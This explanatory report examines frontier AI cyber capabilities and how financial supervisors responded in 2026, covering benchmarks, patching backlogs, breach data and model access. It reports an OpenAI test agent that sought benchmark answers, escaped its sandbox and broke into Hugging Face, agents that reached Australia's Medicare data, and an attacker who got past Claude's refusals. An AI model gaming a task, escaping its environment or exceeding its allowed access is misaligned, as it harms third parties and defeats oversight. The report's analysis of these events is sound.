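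Mythos Preview solved 17% of the cases, but some of the flaws cannot be turned into this kind of exploit. The benchmark paper estimates that 60–70% can, which would raise Mythos Preview's score to roughly 27% of the solvable cases. Its successful runs took 55 minutes on average. GPT-5.5's took 50 minutes and cost about $23 each. These times fit the ESRB's estimate that this work takes minutes or hours, at least for the minority of flaws that the models could exploit.

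The right-hand column is more useful to a bank. Ordinary defences stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's otherwise successful exploits and more than 80% of GPT-5.5's. A supervisor can check whether a bank has such defences switched on more easily than whether it could withstand an unreleased model. But even with the defences on, Mythos Preview solved three times as many cases as Claude Opus 4.6 did with them off.

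The table probably exaggerates Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5. An attacker could use any flaw that works, and if any route to the secret counts, Mythos Preview leads by 226 to 210. GPT-5.5 did better on the Linux kernel, with 22 successes to 12. Mythos Preview was also given an extra file of instructions, and Wang and colleagues worked with Anthropic to obtain its results. Each model had one attempt per case. In a longer trial, Mythos Preview was still adding successes after two hours, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 had stopped within the first 30 minutes.

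Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's normal safety filters on, and the filters stopped every attempt. This is encouraging for public versions with such filters, but the researchers used their ordinary prompts and did not try to trick the filters, as a criminal would.

The benchmark exists partly because older ones had become too easy. Anthropic said no public exploit benchmark was hard enough for Mythos Preview at the time of its release. Newer models have been tested since the spring scores were published. In its technical report for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says the model equals or beats Mythos 5 across the company's internal cyber tests and substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on ExploitGym. Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, so they carry less weight than AISI's.

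### How fast the models are improving

To compare models over time, AISI converts their results on narrow tasks, such as the capture-the-flag ones, into a time horizon. This is how long a task, measured by the time a human expert would need, a model can complete with a given reliability. At 80% reliability, the level AISI mainly uses, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In February 2026 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its estimate the previous November had been eight months. As a formula:

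horizon after m months = starting horizon × 2^(m ÷ 4.7)

Starting from 16 minutes, this gives about 94 minutes a year later. A doubling time of eight months would give 45.

The estimate does not depend on any one model, since the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left models out one at a time. Results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models on software engineering, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. The human times used for comparison are weaker evidence, because AISI timed real experts on little more than a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

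Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both performed well above the trend, but AISI could not tell by how much because its longest task takes a human 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a deliberately low limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The 4.7-month figure therefore describes progress before these two models. AISI left open whether they marked a faster trend or a single jump, and it does not treat its curve as a forecast.

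### Whether Mythos Preview was overhyped

Sceptics pointed out in the spring that GPT-5.5 had scored about as well as Mythos Preview and had gone on general sale without a catastrophe. This raised the possibility that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger and that supervisors had reacted to a marketing campaign. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The paper distinguishes finding vulnerabilities from exploiting them, which Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview had not done.

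Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index of how well models exploit vulnerabilities, and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead, with an overlapping interval of one to five months. The index includes AISI's tests and ExploitGym, so it does not independently confirm their results.

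Epoch AI also found that the two models had looked equal because some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. The partners in Project Glasswing received a stronger version on 7 April. AISI's first results also came from an earlier version, so the most careful public evidence that supervisors had in April understated the capabilities of the model the partners were already using.

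The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is much less clear. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 level in April and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, so many more people were searching. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

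Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had reportedly used other AI scanners before, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than those tools. This is only one project, though, and its code is unusually clean. A bank's internal software, which few outsiders have ever examined, may contain far more undiscovered vulnerabilities.

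Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were "not just hype". It thinks the practical gain in finding flaws comes mostly from fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. Those improvements would help a small bank's security team, which has little time to check false alarms, but they would also help an attacker decide which flaws to try first.

### How long a restricted release lasts

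The time gained by restricting a model's release depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. AISI measures this lag by finding the earlier closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and counting the months between their releases.

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, was the leading open model at the time. It matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on narrow tasks and Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, on the ranges. AISI has few ranges, so it gave less weight to the seven-month figure. It estimated that a full run on a range cost $46 with GLM-5.2, about $85 with either Claude model, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model.

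AISI warned that it could not tell from the estimate whether open models would make the same jump as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The first evidence suggested they might not. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, and AISI tested it with CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On another benchmark, ExploitBench, it did not produce the most serious type of exploit for any of 41 flaws, while the best American models did so for 20 on average.

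Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, largely closed that gap. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that the two models performed about equally on three new ranges with stronger security measures. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Mythos 5 dates from June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, a lag of four or five months. AISI concluded that the lag had stayed broadly the same.

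Epoch AI had rated Mythos 5 as modestly better than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. If that is right, anyone could download a model comparable to Mythos Preview about seven months after Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release. Banks that used those months to clear their backlog of unpatched software gained a lasting benefit.

If the lag stays at four to seven months, open-weight models with skills similar to those of the models that solved Zero Energy would appear in the first half of 2027.

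## Data on vulnerabilities, attacks and incidents

Supervisors also need to know how often attackers use such models against real organisations, but nobody counts this directly. Attackers do not report which tools they used, and victims often cannot tell. Supervisors therefore rely on records that others keep for their own purposes, such as public lists of software flaws, AI companies' records of banned accounts, and security firms' records of breaches they have investigated. Many publishers of these records sell AI models or protection against attacks.

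### Critical vulnerabilities since 2018

Researchers and software makers use a shared catalogue to publish the software flaws they find. Each flaw gets a CVE number (for "common vulnerabilities and exposures") and usually a severity score out of ten. The score is higher if the flaw is easy to exploit, requires no special access and could cause severe damage. In *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) counted critical flaws, those scoring nine or more. They used data downloaded on 18 May 2026 from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Critical flaws averaged about seven a day in 2018–21, ten a day in 2022–25 and almost 20 a day from 1 April 2026.

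The last figure covers only seven weeks. Aldasoro and colleagues say the jump may relate to Mythos Preview and other new models, but they warn that the count also grows with the software industry and the number of people looking for flaws. Anthropic's scanning of open-source software cannot explain most of the jump. Ten extra critical flaws a day for seven weeks is nearly 500, but Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) shows that this scanning had led to only 230 CVE records of any severity by November. The companies in Project Glasswing may have contributed more.

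A higher count of published flaws can be good news, because the flaws already existed and firms can now fix them. But a bank's security team has about twice as many critical flaws to assess each day as it did last year.

### The estimated cost of an attack

Aldasoro and colleagues also estimated an attacker's computing costs. They assumed that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens and multiplied this by cloud companies' prices. An attack using Mythos Preview would cost $5,000 to $10,000, depending on the share of tokens the model writes, which cost more than those it reads. The same attack would cost about a fifth as much with other frontier models, such as GPT-5.5, and $50 to $100 with cheap models, such as DeepSeek.

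These are prices per attempt, not per success. In AISI's first test, which allowed the same number of tokens, Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three runs out of ten. At that rate, an attacker would spend an average of about $17,000 to $33,000 per success. The DeepSeek figure is more misleading, because the calculation assumes the same number of tokens for every model, whether or not it could complete the attack.

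AISI's own estimates for a run on a range were far lower, at $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Discounts that providers give on text a model has already read may explain part of the gap. None of these figures includes the cost of the people and servers that a real attack needs. Still, computing costs are unlikely to stop a criminal gang, because even the highest estimate is small compared with what a bank could lose. In May, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

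### Flaws found and fixed in Project Glasswing

By 22 May, Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software. Outsiders cannot check this figure because Anthropic withheld most of the details, which could help attackers exploit unpatched flaws. Anthropic's public count of repairs covers only the open-source software it scanned itself. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post on a security mailing list, records the May figures, which Anthropic last updated on 2 November.

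| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched rose from 6% to 12%, but the number still unpatched tripled. Over the same period, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, while maintainers patched about three.

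In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw, they sometimes fixed flaws without announcing it, and they had too much work. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down. The 90-day period has since ended for the 1,596 flaws reported by then. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, about 60% of the flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some of the reports will have been false alarms, since Anthropic sent 1,129 of them without an independent check.

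The model also overrates the severity of what it finds. Human reviewers, mostly at six outside firms engaged by Anthropic, checked 1,752 suspected flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed 91% as real but only 62% as high or critical.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move" and complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release details. Garrity, whose employer VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, found in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic's public ledger listed only 27 fixed flaws nearly three weeks after its launch, although Anthropic had counted 88 published advisories. Anthropic has since published details of many more flaws, including some in the widely used programs OpenSSL and nginx, so the complaint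 about secrecy is weaker than it was in June, but the complaint about patching still stands.

### Accounts banned for hacking

AI companies can see what attackers ask a model to do, while victims cannot. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches 13,873 observed actions to a standard catalogue of attack techniques and gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

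The score combines how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed, and how much harm the activity caused or could have caused. Guru and colleagues add the three parts instead of multiplying them, so an account can get a high score even if it has no known victim. The score therefore measures how worrying the activity was rather than whether an attack succeeded.

Most of the activity was preparation. About two-thirds of the accounts used Claude to develop malicious software. Only 54 of the 832 used it to move between machines inside a victim's network, a skill AISI's ranges test. Those 54 accounts averaged a risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Over the year, users asked for less help with phishing (tricking people with fake messages) and more with tasks attackers carry out after breaking in.

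With this many accounts, the rise from 33% to 56% is too large to be due to chance, but the way Anthropic selected the accounts may explain some of it. The study includes only accounts that Anthropic knew enough about to classify. The share of risky accounts could have risen because investigators got better at spotting serious attackers, or because minor offenders moved to other companies' models. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed. They could not study attackers Anthropic failed to catch, or those who run open-weight models on their own computers, where no company can monitor them.

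Anthropic's commercial interests are mixed, because evidence of misuse embarrasses the company but also makes its models look powerful and supports its case for restricting them. The study covers the period before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it shows what attackers did with models that anyone could use.

### How breaches begin

The American telecoms company Verizon, which also sells security services, publishes a widely used annual study of data breaches. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that attackers gained entry by exploiting a software vulnerability in 31% of breaches. Exploitation overtook stolen credentials, such as passwords, for the first time in the study's 19 years. According to Security Point Break (2026), the previous year's figure was 20%, and the study covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches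 in 145 countries.

Credential abuse fell to 13%, partly because Verizon now has a separate count for pretexting, in which an attacker deceives someone with an invented story.

Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the critical vulnerabilities on a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, down from 38% the year before. The list also grew, so the lower percentage doesn't necessarily mean they did less work. For example, a hypothetical organisation that fixed 38 of 100 listed flaws one year and 40 of 154 the next would show the same fall while fixing more flaws. Verizon, quoted in Insurance Journal (2026), described the problem as "too many vulnerabilities and not enough time for patching all of them". Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* gives the previous year's median time to patch as 32 days, and CPO Magazine reports an increase of almost two weeks. Tenable, which sells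 tools for managing vulnerabilities, supplied some of the data.

Verizon's press release for its data breach study says AI has cut the time attackers need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours. But CPO Magazine reports that the study's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation more to slow patching than to AI. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the study covers November 2024 to October 2025, so it cannot show the effect of Mythos Preview, which came later.

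The sample is not random either. Verizon gets its cases from police forces, forensic firms, law firms, insurers and others, so it probably misses many breaches that victims never noticed or dealt with quietly. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), which draws on a different mix of cases from the company's own clients, found that identity weaknesses, such as stolen passwords, played a material role in almost 90% of its investigations. The two results are compatible, because Verizon's 13% covers only how attackers first got in, while Palo Alto counts weaknesses that mattered at any stage. An attacker who enters through a software flaw may still need a stolen password to go further. Palo Alto sells products to prevent such attacks.

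In Verizon's study, third parties were involved in 48% of breaches, a 60% increase on the year before. This may be the study's most worrying figure for financial stability. It supports the concern about shared suppliers, although the study does not show how often one supplier's failure hit many financial firms at once.

### Intrusions in Mexico and at Hugging Face

Case studies can show what AI did in a particular attack, but not how common such attacks are. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies and took more than 150 gigabytes of sensitive data. Crisanto and colleagues describe the case using an investigation by the company Gambit Security. The data related to up to 195 million people, more than the population of Mexico, so the figure presumably includes duplicates or people who have died.

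The attacker used two commercial products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Gambit estimated that Claude Code carried out 75% of the remote hacking activity. Claude refused some requests, but the attacker got around the refusals. A person directed the campaign and broke into several agencies by hand. AI mainly let this person do work that would normally need a team of analysts, and do it much faster. Crisanto and colleagues add that ordinary measures, such as patching and changing passwords, could have dealt with many of the weaknesses.

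In July 2026, during an OpenAI test, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, with no criminal involved. OpenAI had told the agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, to solve problems based on the ExploitGym benchmark. The agent, which used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, tried to obtain the answers instead and escaped from its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. Hugging Face reported limited access to internal data and credentials, but no changes to its public resources. It used AI in its defence to analyse more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days.

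The Hugging Face incident is better evidence than a cyber range test because Hugging Face was a real company that did not know about the test. OpenAI and Hugging Face also both published accounts of the incident. But OpenAI had relaxed the normal safeguards and provided a lot of computing power, so the incident does not show what a criminal could do with the public version of a model.

OpenAI's agents also broke into Australia's Medicare database, which holds personal data on most of the country's residents. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reports that OpenAI did not tell Australian officials until several weeks later. OpenAI has since changed its rules to require prompt notification. Because of such delays, a count of AI incidents may omit some that the developer already knows about.

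### Attacks on financial firms

Few AI-enabled attacks on financial firms are public. The best documented took place in South Korea and came to light on 30 September 2026. Smalley calls them the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. At Shinhan Bank, the attackers reached a service used by loan recruiters and exposed the data of about 25,000 customers, according to The Straits Times' *AI tools suspected in South Korea's Shinhan Bank hack, Yonhap says* (2026). The data included names, phone numbers, incomes and borrowing limits.

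By 14 October, Korea's Financial Services Commission had counted about 100,000 exposed records and 16 affected firms, including banks, lenders, payment companies and crypto businesses. *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) reports that regulators had found no evidence of stolen account or card numbers. The damage varied widely between firms. KB Kookmin Bank had 119 affected customers and Hana Bank had 89, according to *CEOs of major banks grilled at Assembly audit over AI cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026).

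Officials still described the use of AI agents as suspected. The most specific evidence came from CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such attacks and is a partner in Project Glasswing. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike traced the activity to a possible Chinese-speaking attacker seeking money, who used a Chinese automated security-testing tool and the models DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. None of these is a restricted model like Mythos Preview, so restricting that model could not have prevented the attacks.

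Regulators also inspected 555 financial firms and found security deficiencies at 130 (23%). Common problems included missing patches, unsupported systems, and a lack of round-the-clock monitoring. These figures show how exposed the sector was, but not whether the attackers exploited the same deficiencies.

Two other reports have less public detail. Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* describes the theft of passwords and other details from more than 400 Latin American institutions, including banks and payment apps. In November, India's cyber security agency, CERT-In, warned that AI-assisted attackers were abusing trusted business processes at financial and technology firms. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports that these attacks led to unauthorised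 payments, which goes beyond the data theft seen in Korea.

These reports describe stolen data and money, but none describes a halted payment system or a bank run. In the ESRB's terms, the Korean attacks are closer to systematic risk than to systemic risk, because they hit many firms without impairing the financial system. Other cases may not be publicly known, because banks have good reasons to keep attacks quiet and investigators may find no trace of AI even when the attacker used it.

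### Known weaknesses and faster attacks

Security experts disagree about how much AI has changed the threat. Some believe AI has transformed it, and the security industry has published figures that support this view. Crisanto and colleagues cite CrowdStrike's findings that AI-enabled attacks rose by 89% in 2025 and that criminals took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they entered to another. That was 65% faster than the year before, which implies an earlier average of about 48 minutes. CrowdStrike can measure this time fairly directly on its customers' networks, but the 89% figure is less certain because it depends on recognising which attackers used AI.

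CrowdStrike has also predicted that people will find more vulnerabilities in six months than in the previous 30 years. Published critical flaws were far below that pace in the spring. At 20 a day, six months would add about 3,700, compared with roughly 25,000 in 2018–25 alone. The prediction could still be right, because it counts flaws found, and Anthropic's backlog shows that few of those reach the public catalogue.

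Others argue that AI mainly speeds up familiar attacks, and that weak authentication and unpatched known flaws still cause most breaches. The Mexican case and Verizon's study support this view. The Hugging Face incident is the clearest evidence against it, because the agent found and used an unknown vulnerability that patching could not have removed, although that agent included an unreleased model.

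Supervisors' response depends partly on whether attackers mostly use known or unknown flaws. If they mostly use known flaws, banks can do a great deal to protect themselves by following existing rules more quickly. If attacks through unknown flaws become common, banks will depend more on detecting intruders and recovering from attacks. For now, most of the evidence from real attacks points to known flaws, but AI can make these more dangerous too. A bank with an unpatched server has often been safe only because no skilled attacker had time to look for it, and cheap AI agents can search many more firms.

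Verizon's figures are too old to show how much this has happened. If Verizon keeps the same schedule, its next report will cover November 2025 to October 2026 and will be the first to include attacks made after Mythos Preview was announced.

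## Briefings from AI developers and early access to models

Much of what supervisors knew about Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 came from Anthropic and the few banks with access to it. This was because supervisors receive breach statistics many months after the attacks, while a developer learns what its model can do before release and the first customers soon see what it finds in their own software.

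### The April meeting in Washington

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of America's largest banks to the Treasury at short notice. They called in the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Jamie Dimon of JPMorganChase could not attend. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that officials were worried about systemic risk. Without him, the meeting might have looked like part of the Trump administration's separate dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk.

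Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) reports that the officials told the executives to take the model seriously and run it against their own systems to find weaknesses. The officials did not describe a specific threat to any bank. Within days, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were testing the model. They could soon learn whether it finds weaknesses in a financial institution's systems, which none of Anthropic's public examples had covered. The closest example was a browser attack that let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

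A source quoted by RTÉ said Anthropic had briefed senior US officials and important companies before releasing the model, which fits the timing of the meeting. Banks had also raised fears. Mueller (2026) reports in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* that Bessent became involved in AI policy partly because of warnings about the Federal Reserve's payment systems, where an outage would stop banks from sending money.

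Nobody has published what Anthropic told the officials, and the officials' descriptions differ in tone. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that week that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Fox News reported that Bessent later called the meeting "less dramatic" than it had seemed.

Members of Congress complained that little had followed from the Treasury meeting. On 3 June, Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Bessent that he and the banking agencies had "merely convened a meeting" and asked Anthropic for access, while the administration was cutting the number of bank examiners. Those examiners would have to check what the banks found. On 8 June, two months after the meeting, Maxine Waters (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee,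 asked six large banks how they were sharing the model's findings with their regulators and with other banks.

### The UK meetings and the word "prepared"

Other countries moved almost as quickly. The Bank of Canada met its major banks on 10 April. The Bank of England used an existing body, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), in which financial firms and authorities prepare together for serious disruption. The Bank chairs it jointly with UK Finance, the banks' trade association. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026) reports that the Bank put the model on the agenda of CMORG and its AI taskforce, with the Treasury, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the NCSC taking part. The NCSC could contribute intelligence about attackers, probably in more depth than Anthropic or the banks could.

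CMORG met on 22 April and declared the industry "prepared" for frontier AI and its wider risks, according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026).

The statement is weak evidence. British banks had not yet been able to run Mythos Preview on their own systems, so they did not know what it would find. AISI had tested an earlier version of the model than the one Anthropic's partners were using. CMORG's crisis exercise did not take place until October, and the group was partly judging its own members. Firms may have been "prepared" in a narrower sense, because UK rules already require them to plan on the assumption that disruption will happen, but a bank can have a good recovery plan without knowing how many vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit.

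In May, CMORG brought firms together with AISI and the NCSC and ran a webinar on reducing the risks. In June, it issued guidance that the NCSC had helped to develop. This work suggests that the group was still preparing. By July, the Bank of England was asking whether firms' ability to recover from an attack was good enough, which is hard to reconcile with the confidence expressed in April.

### The planned briefing for the Financial Stability Board

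The FSB began by pooling what its members knew about Anthropic's Mythos. In Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada and head of the FSB committee that monitors risks, says that the board would share what it had "so that everybody is working with the right information". Officials outside the United States were worried that they had little access to the model, but Macklem said, "There is no immediate cyber attack, there is no immediate crisis."

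On 18 May the Financial Times reported that Anthropic would brief the FSB at the request of its chair, Andrew Bailey. According to Palyekar's *Anthropic to brief global financial watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos*, the company would brief leading finance ministries and central banks on weaknesses that Mythos had identified in the global financial system. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither Anthropic nor the FSB responded to its questions. The Next Web's *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board* adds that nobody had disclosed a date.

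It is still unclear whether the briefing took place. Bailey wrote to Parliament about frontier AI seven weeks later and mentioned both the FSB's work and the Bank's contacts with AI companies, but no briefing. The FSB's summary of *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026) does not mention one either, although it urges authorities to support safe model release "on a global basis". These omissions are weak evidence, because a confidential meeting might well leave no public record. In June the FSB published draft guidance on AI for consultation, with a section on cyber risk that draws on early lessons from frontier models. Those lessons could equally have come from Anthropic or from the FSB's own members.

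If the briefing did happen, its content would have depended on what Anthropic knew about banks. The banks searched their own systems, so Anthropic presumably knew only about the flaws in them that the banks chose to share.

### The Bank of England's information-sharing forum

In July the Bank of England set up a more regular channel, the Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum, where the information comes from firms that use the models rather than from the developers. According to the Bank of England's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* (2026), the members are systemically important banks and financial market infrastructures in UK-headquartered groups. They meet with the FCA, the Treasury and the NCSC to share what they have learned from using frontier AI for cyber defence. That definition of membership excludes smaller banks, insurers and the British arms of foreign banks.

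The Bank publishes articles on themes from these discussions for the rest of the sector, and warns that parts of them will go out of date. The articles set no new regulatory expectations, so no firm has to act on the findings. This probably also makes the firms in the discussions more candid, since a firm that admits to a problem is less likely to see it turned into a rule.

*Frontier AI* (2026), published by the Bank of England on 2 September, reports the Forum's findings on "harnesses". A harness is everything around a model that makes it a usable tool, including the data it receives, the programs it can run, and the checks on its output. Firms reported that access to a powerful model was unlikely to give them a reliable defence without a harness. In some scanning systems, several AI agents each looked for a different type of flaw and checked one another's results before a person saw them,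 which saved engineers from investigating false alarms.

Firms also had to decide how much information to give the model. It works best when it has the source code, a map of the bank's systems and details of its security controls. If an attacker got into the harness, they would find all of this in one place and could use it to plan an attack on the bank. Some firms therefore keep certain code and business areas away from the model, and firms are exploring using isolated copies of their systems. Most consider it riskier to run the model directly on live networks, especially with its safeguards off.

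Dealing with flaws was often harder than finding them. Staff have to confirm each one, decide how urgent it is and repair it without breaking something else, and they can handle only so many. Firms similarly told the FCA that automated discovery brings limited benefit when the rest of the process cannot keep up. The Forum's members added that some of their suppliers have fewer engineers than they do, so the backlog may move to the suppliers.

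This is the most practical evidence to come out of early access, and it is consistent with the slow pace of repair in open-source software. But the Bank does not say how many firms reported a problem, which models they used, what share of the alarms were false or how many flaws are still open.

### Unequal access and the June directive

The Forum could discuss only the models its members had obtained. O'Donoghue's *UK banks seek access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* reports that Barclays, Lloyds and NatWest were seeking Mythos Preview in April. They were still waiting on 29 May. Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says* (2026) reports Bailey saying that Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis, but that this had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration". Large Japanese banks had received it by then, so the delay did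 not affect every foreign country equally.

Not all American officials had access either. *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), a CNBC report, found that the Federal Reserve went at least three months without the model after warning banks about it. Kevin Warsh, who had succeeded Powell as chair, told the Senate on 15 July that he was still asking for access. "We are not the deciders as to who has access," he said. CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency, had obtained full access about a month earlier. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the White House had not yet given the agency clear instructions on how to use the model.

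| Institution | Publicly known access to restricted models | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Had tested Mythos Preview | April |
| JPMorganChase | Had Mythos Preview as a launch partner | 7 April |
| Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley | Were testing Mythos Preview | 13 April |
| Large Japanese banks | Had received Mythos Preview | 18 May |
| British banks | Were waiting for Mythos Preview | 29 May |
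| CISA | Had full access to Mythos Preview | 17 June |
| Bank of England | Was in contact with developers, but mentioned no access of its own | 9 July |
| Federal Reserve | Was asking for Mythos Preview and other models | 15 July |

Access depended on size as well as nationality. When Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in June, it described them as partners where a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A local bank with 20,000 customers is far below that scale. It might still benefit if its software supplier is a partner, but it would then depend on that supplier to find flaws and distribute fixes.

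The export directive of 12 June added a legal barrier. It applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so an American bank would have had to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from its foreign staff in New York as well as its London office. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. A bank that relied on either model for its defences would have had no time to find a replacement.

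Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, so American and foreign institutions lost access at the same time, but some American companies regained it sooner. On 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return to what the Commerce Secretary called "trusted partners". *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) describes these recipients as American companies. They were without the model for 14 days, while everyone else, including foreign users, waited about 19 days until the government lifted the controls altogether.

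The order probably did little immediate damage to foreign banks, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, few organisations had Mythos 5, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. But it changed how officials saw the risk. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK financial regulators’ tone shifts on AI after frontier models access shock* that after the order, the Bank of England and the FCA began to question whether existing rules were enough for increasingly autonomous AI and growing cyber threats.

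It is unclear how much British banks lost by waiting for Mythos Preview. ThreatCluster's *UK Banks Denied Access to Mythos AI Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), a news aggregator's summary, reports that OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to nine major UK banks in the meantime. GPT-5.5 was close to Mythos Preview in many tests, and the Forum's findings suggest that the harness and the repair team may matter as much as the model. But the version that Anthropic's partners used was probably stronger, and they had it first. A bank with good engineers and a slightly weaker model was probably better placed than a bank with Mythos Preview and nobody to fix what the model found. The large American banks probably had both Mythos Preview and good engineers.

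### What the Bank of England told Parliament

On 25 June, while the directive was in force, members of Parliament asked the Bank of England who was in charge of the response for financial services and whether the government was helping (Treasury Committee, *Correspondence to Bank of England on frontier AI models*, 2026).

In his reply of 9 July, Bailey (2026) called cyber resilience a responsibility shared by regulators, government and the security authorities. In a footnote he named the Treasury as the lead government department for the sector's resilience, but he did not put any one body in charge of the response to frontier AI. He accepted that some restriction on the most powerful models was an important way to manage the danger. He also wanted more international cooperation, because the risks "will not respect geographical borders". These aims can conflict, because each additional country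 with access is another place where someone could steal or misuse a model.

In his letter, Bailey could make little of the Bank's evidence public. He said that the Bank had drawn on a range of sources, including its supervisors' dealings with firms, but that he could not disclose information about individual firms' preparedness or use of AI, so he gave only an overall judgement. For the models' abilities, he cited two sources that were already online, AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's May count of possible flaws in open-source software, which he described as something Anthropic "claimed".

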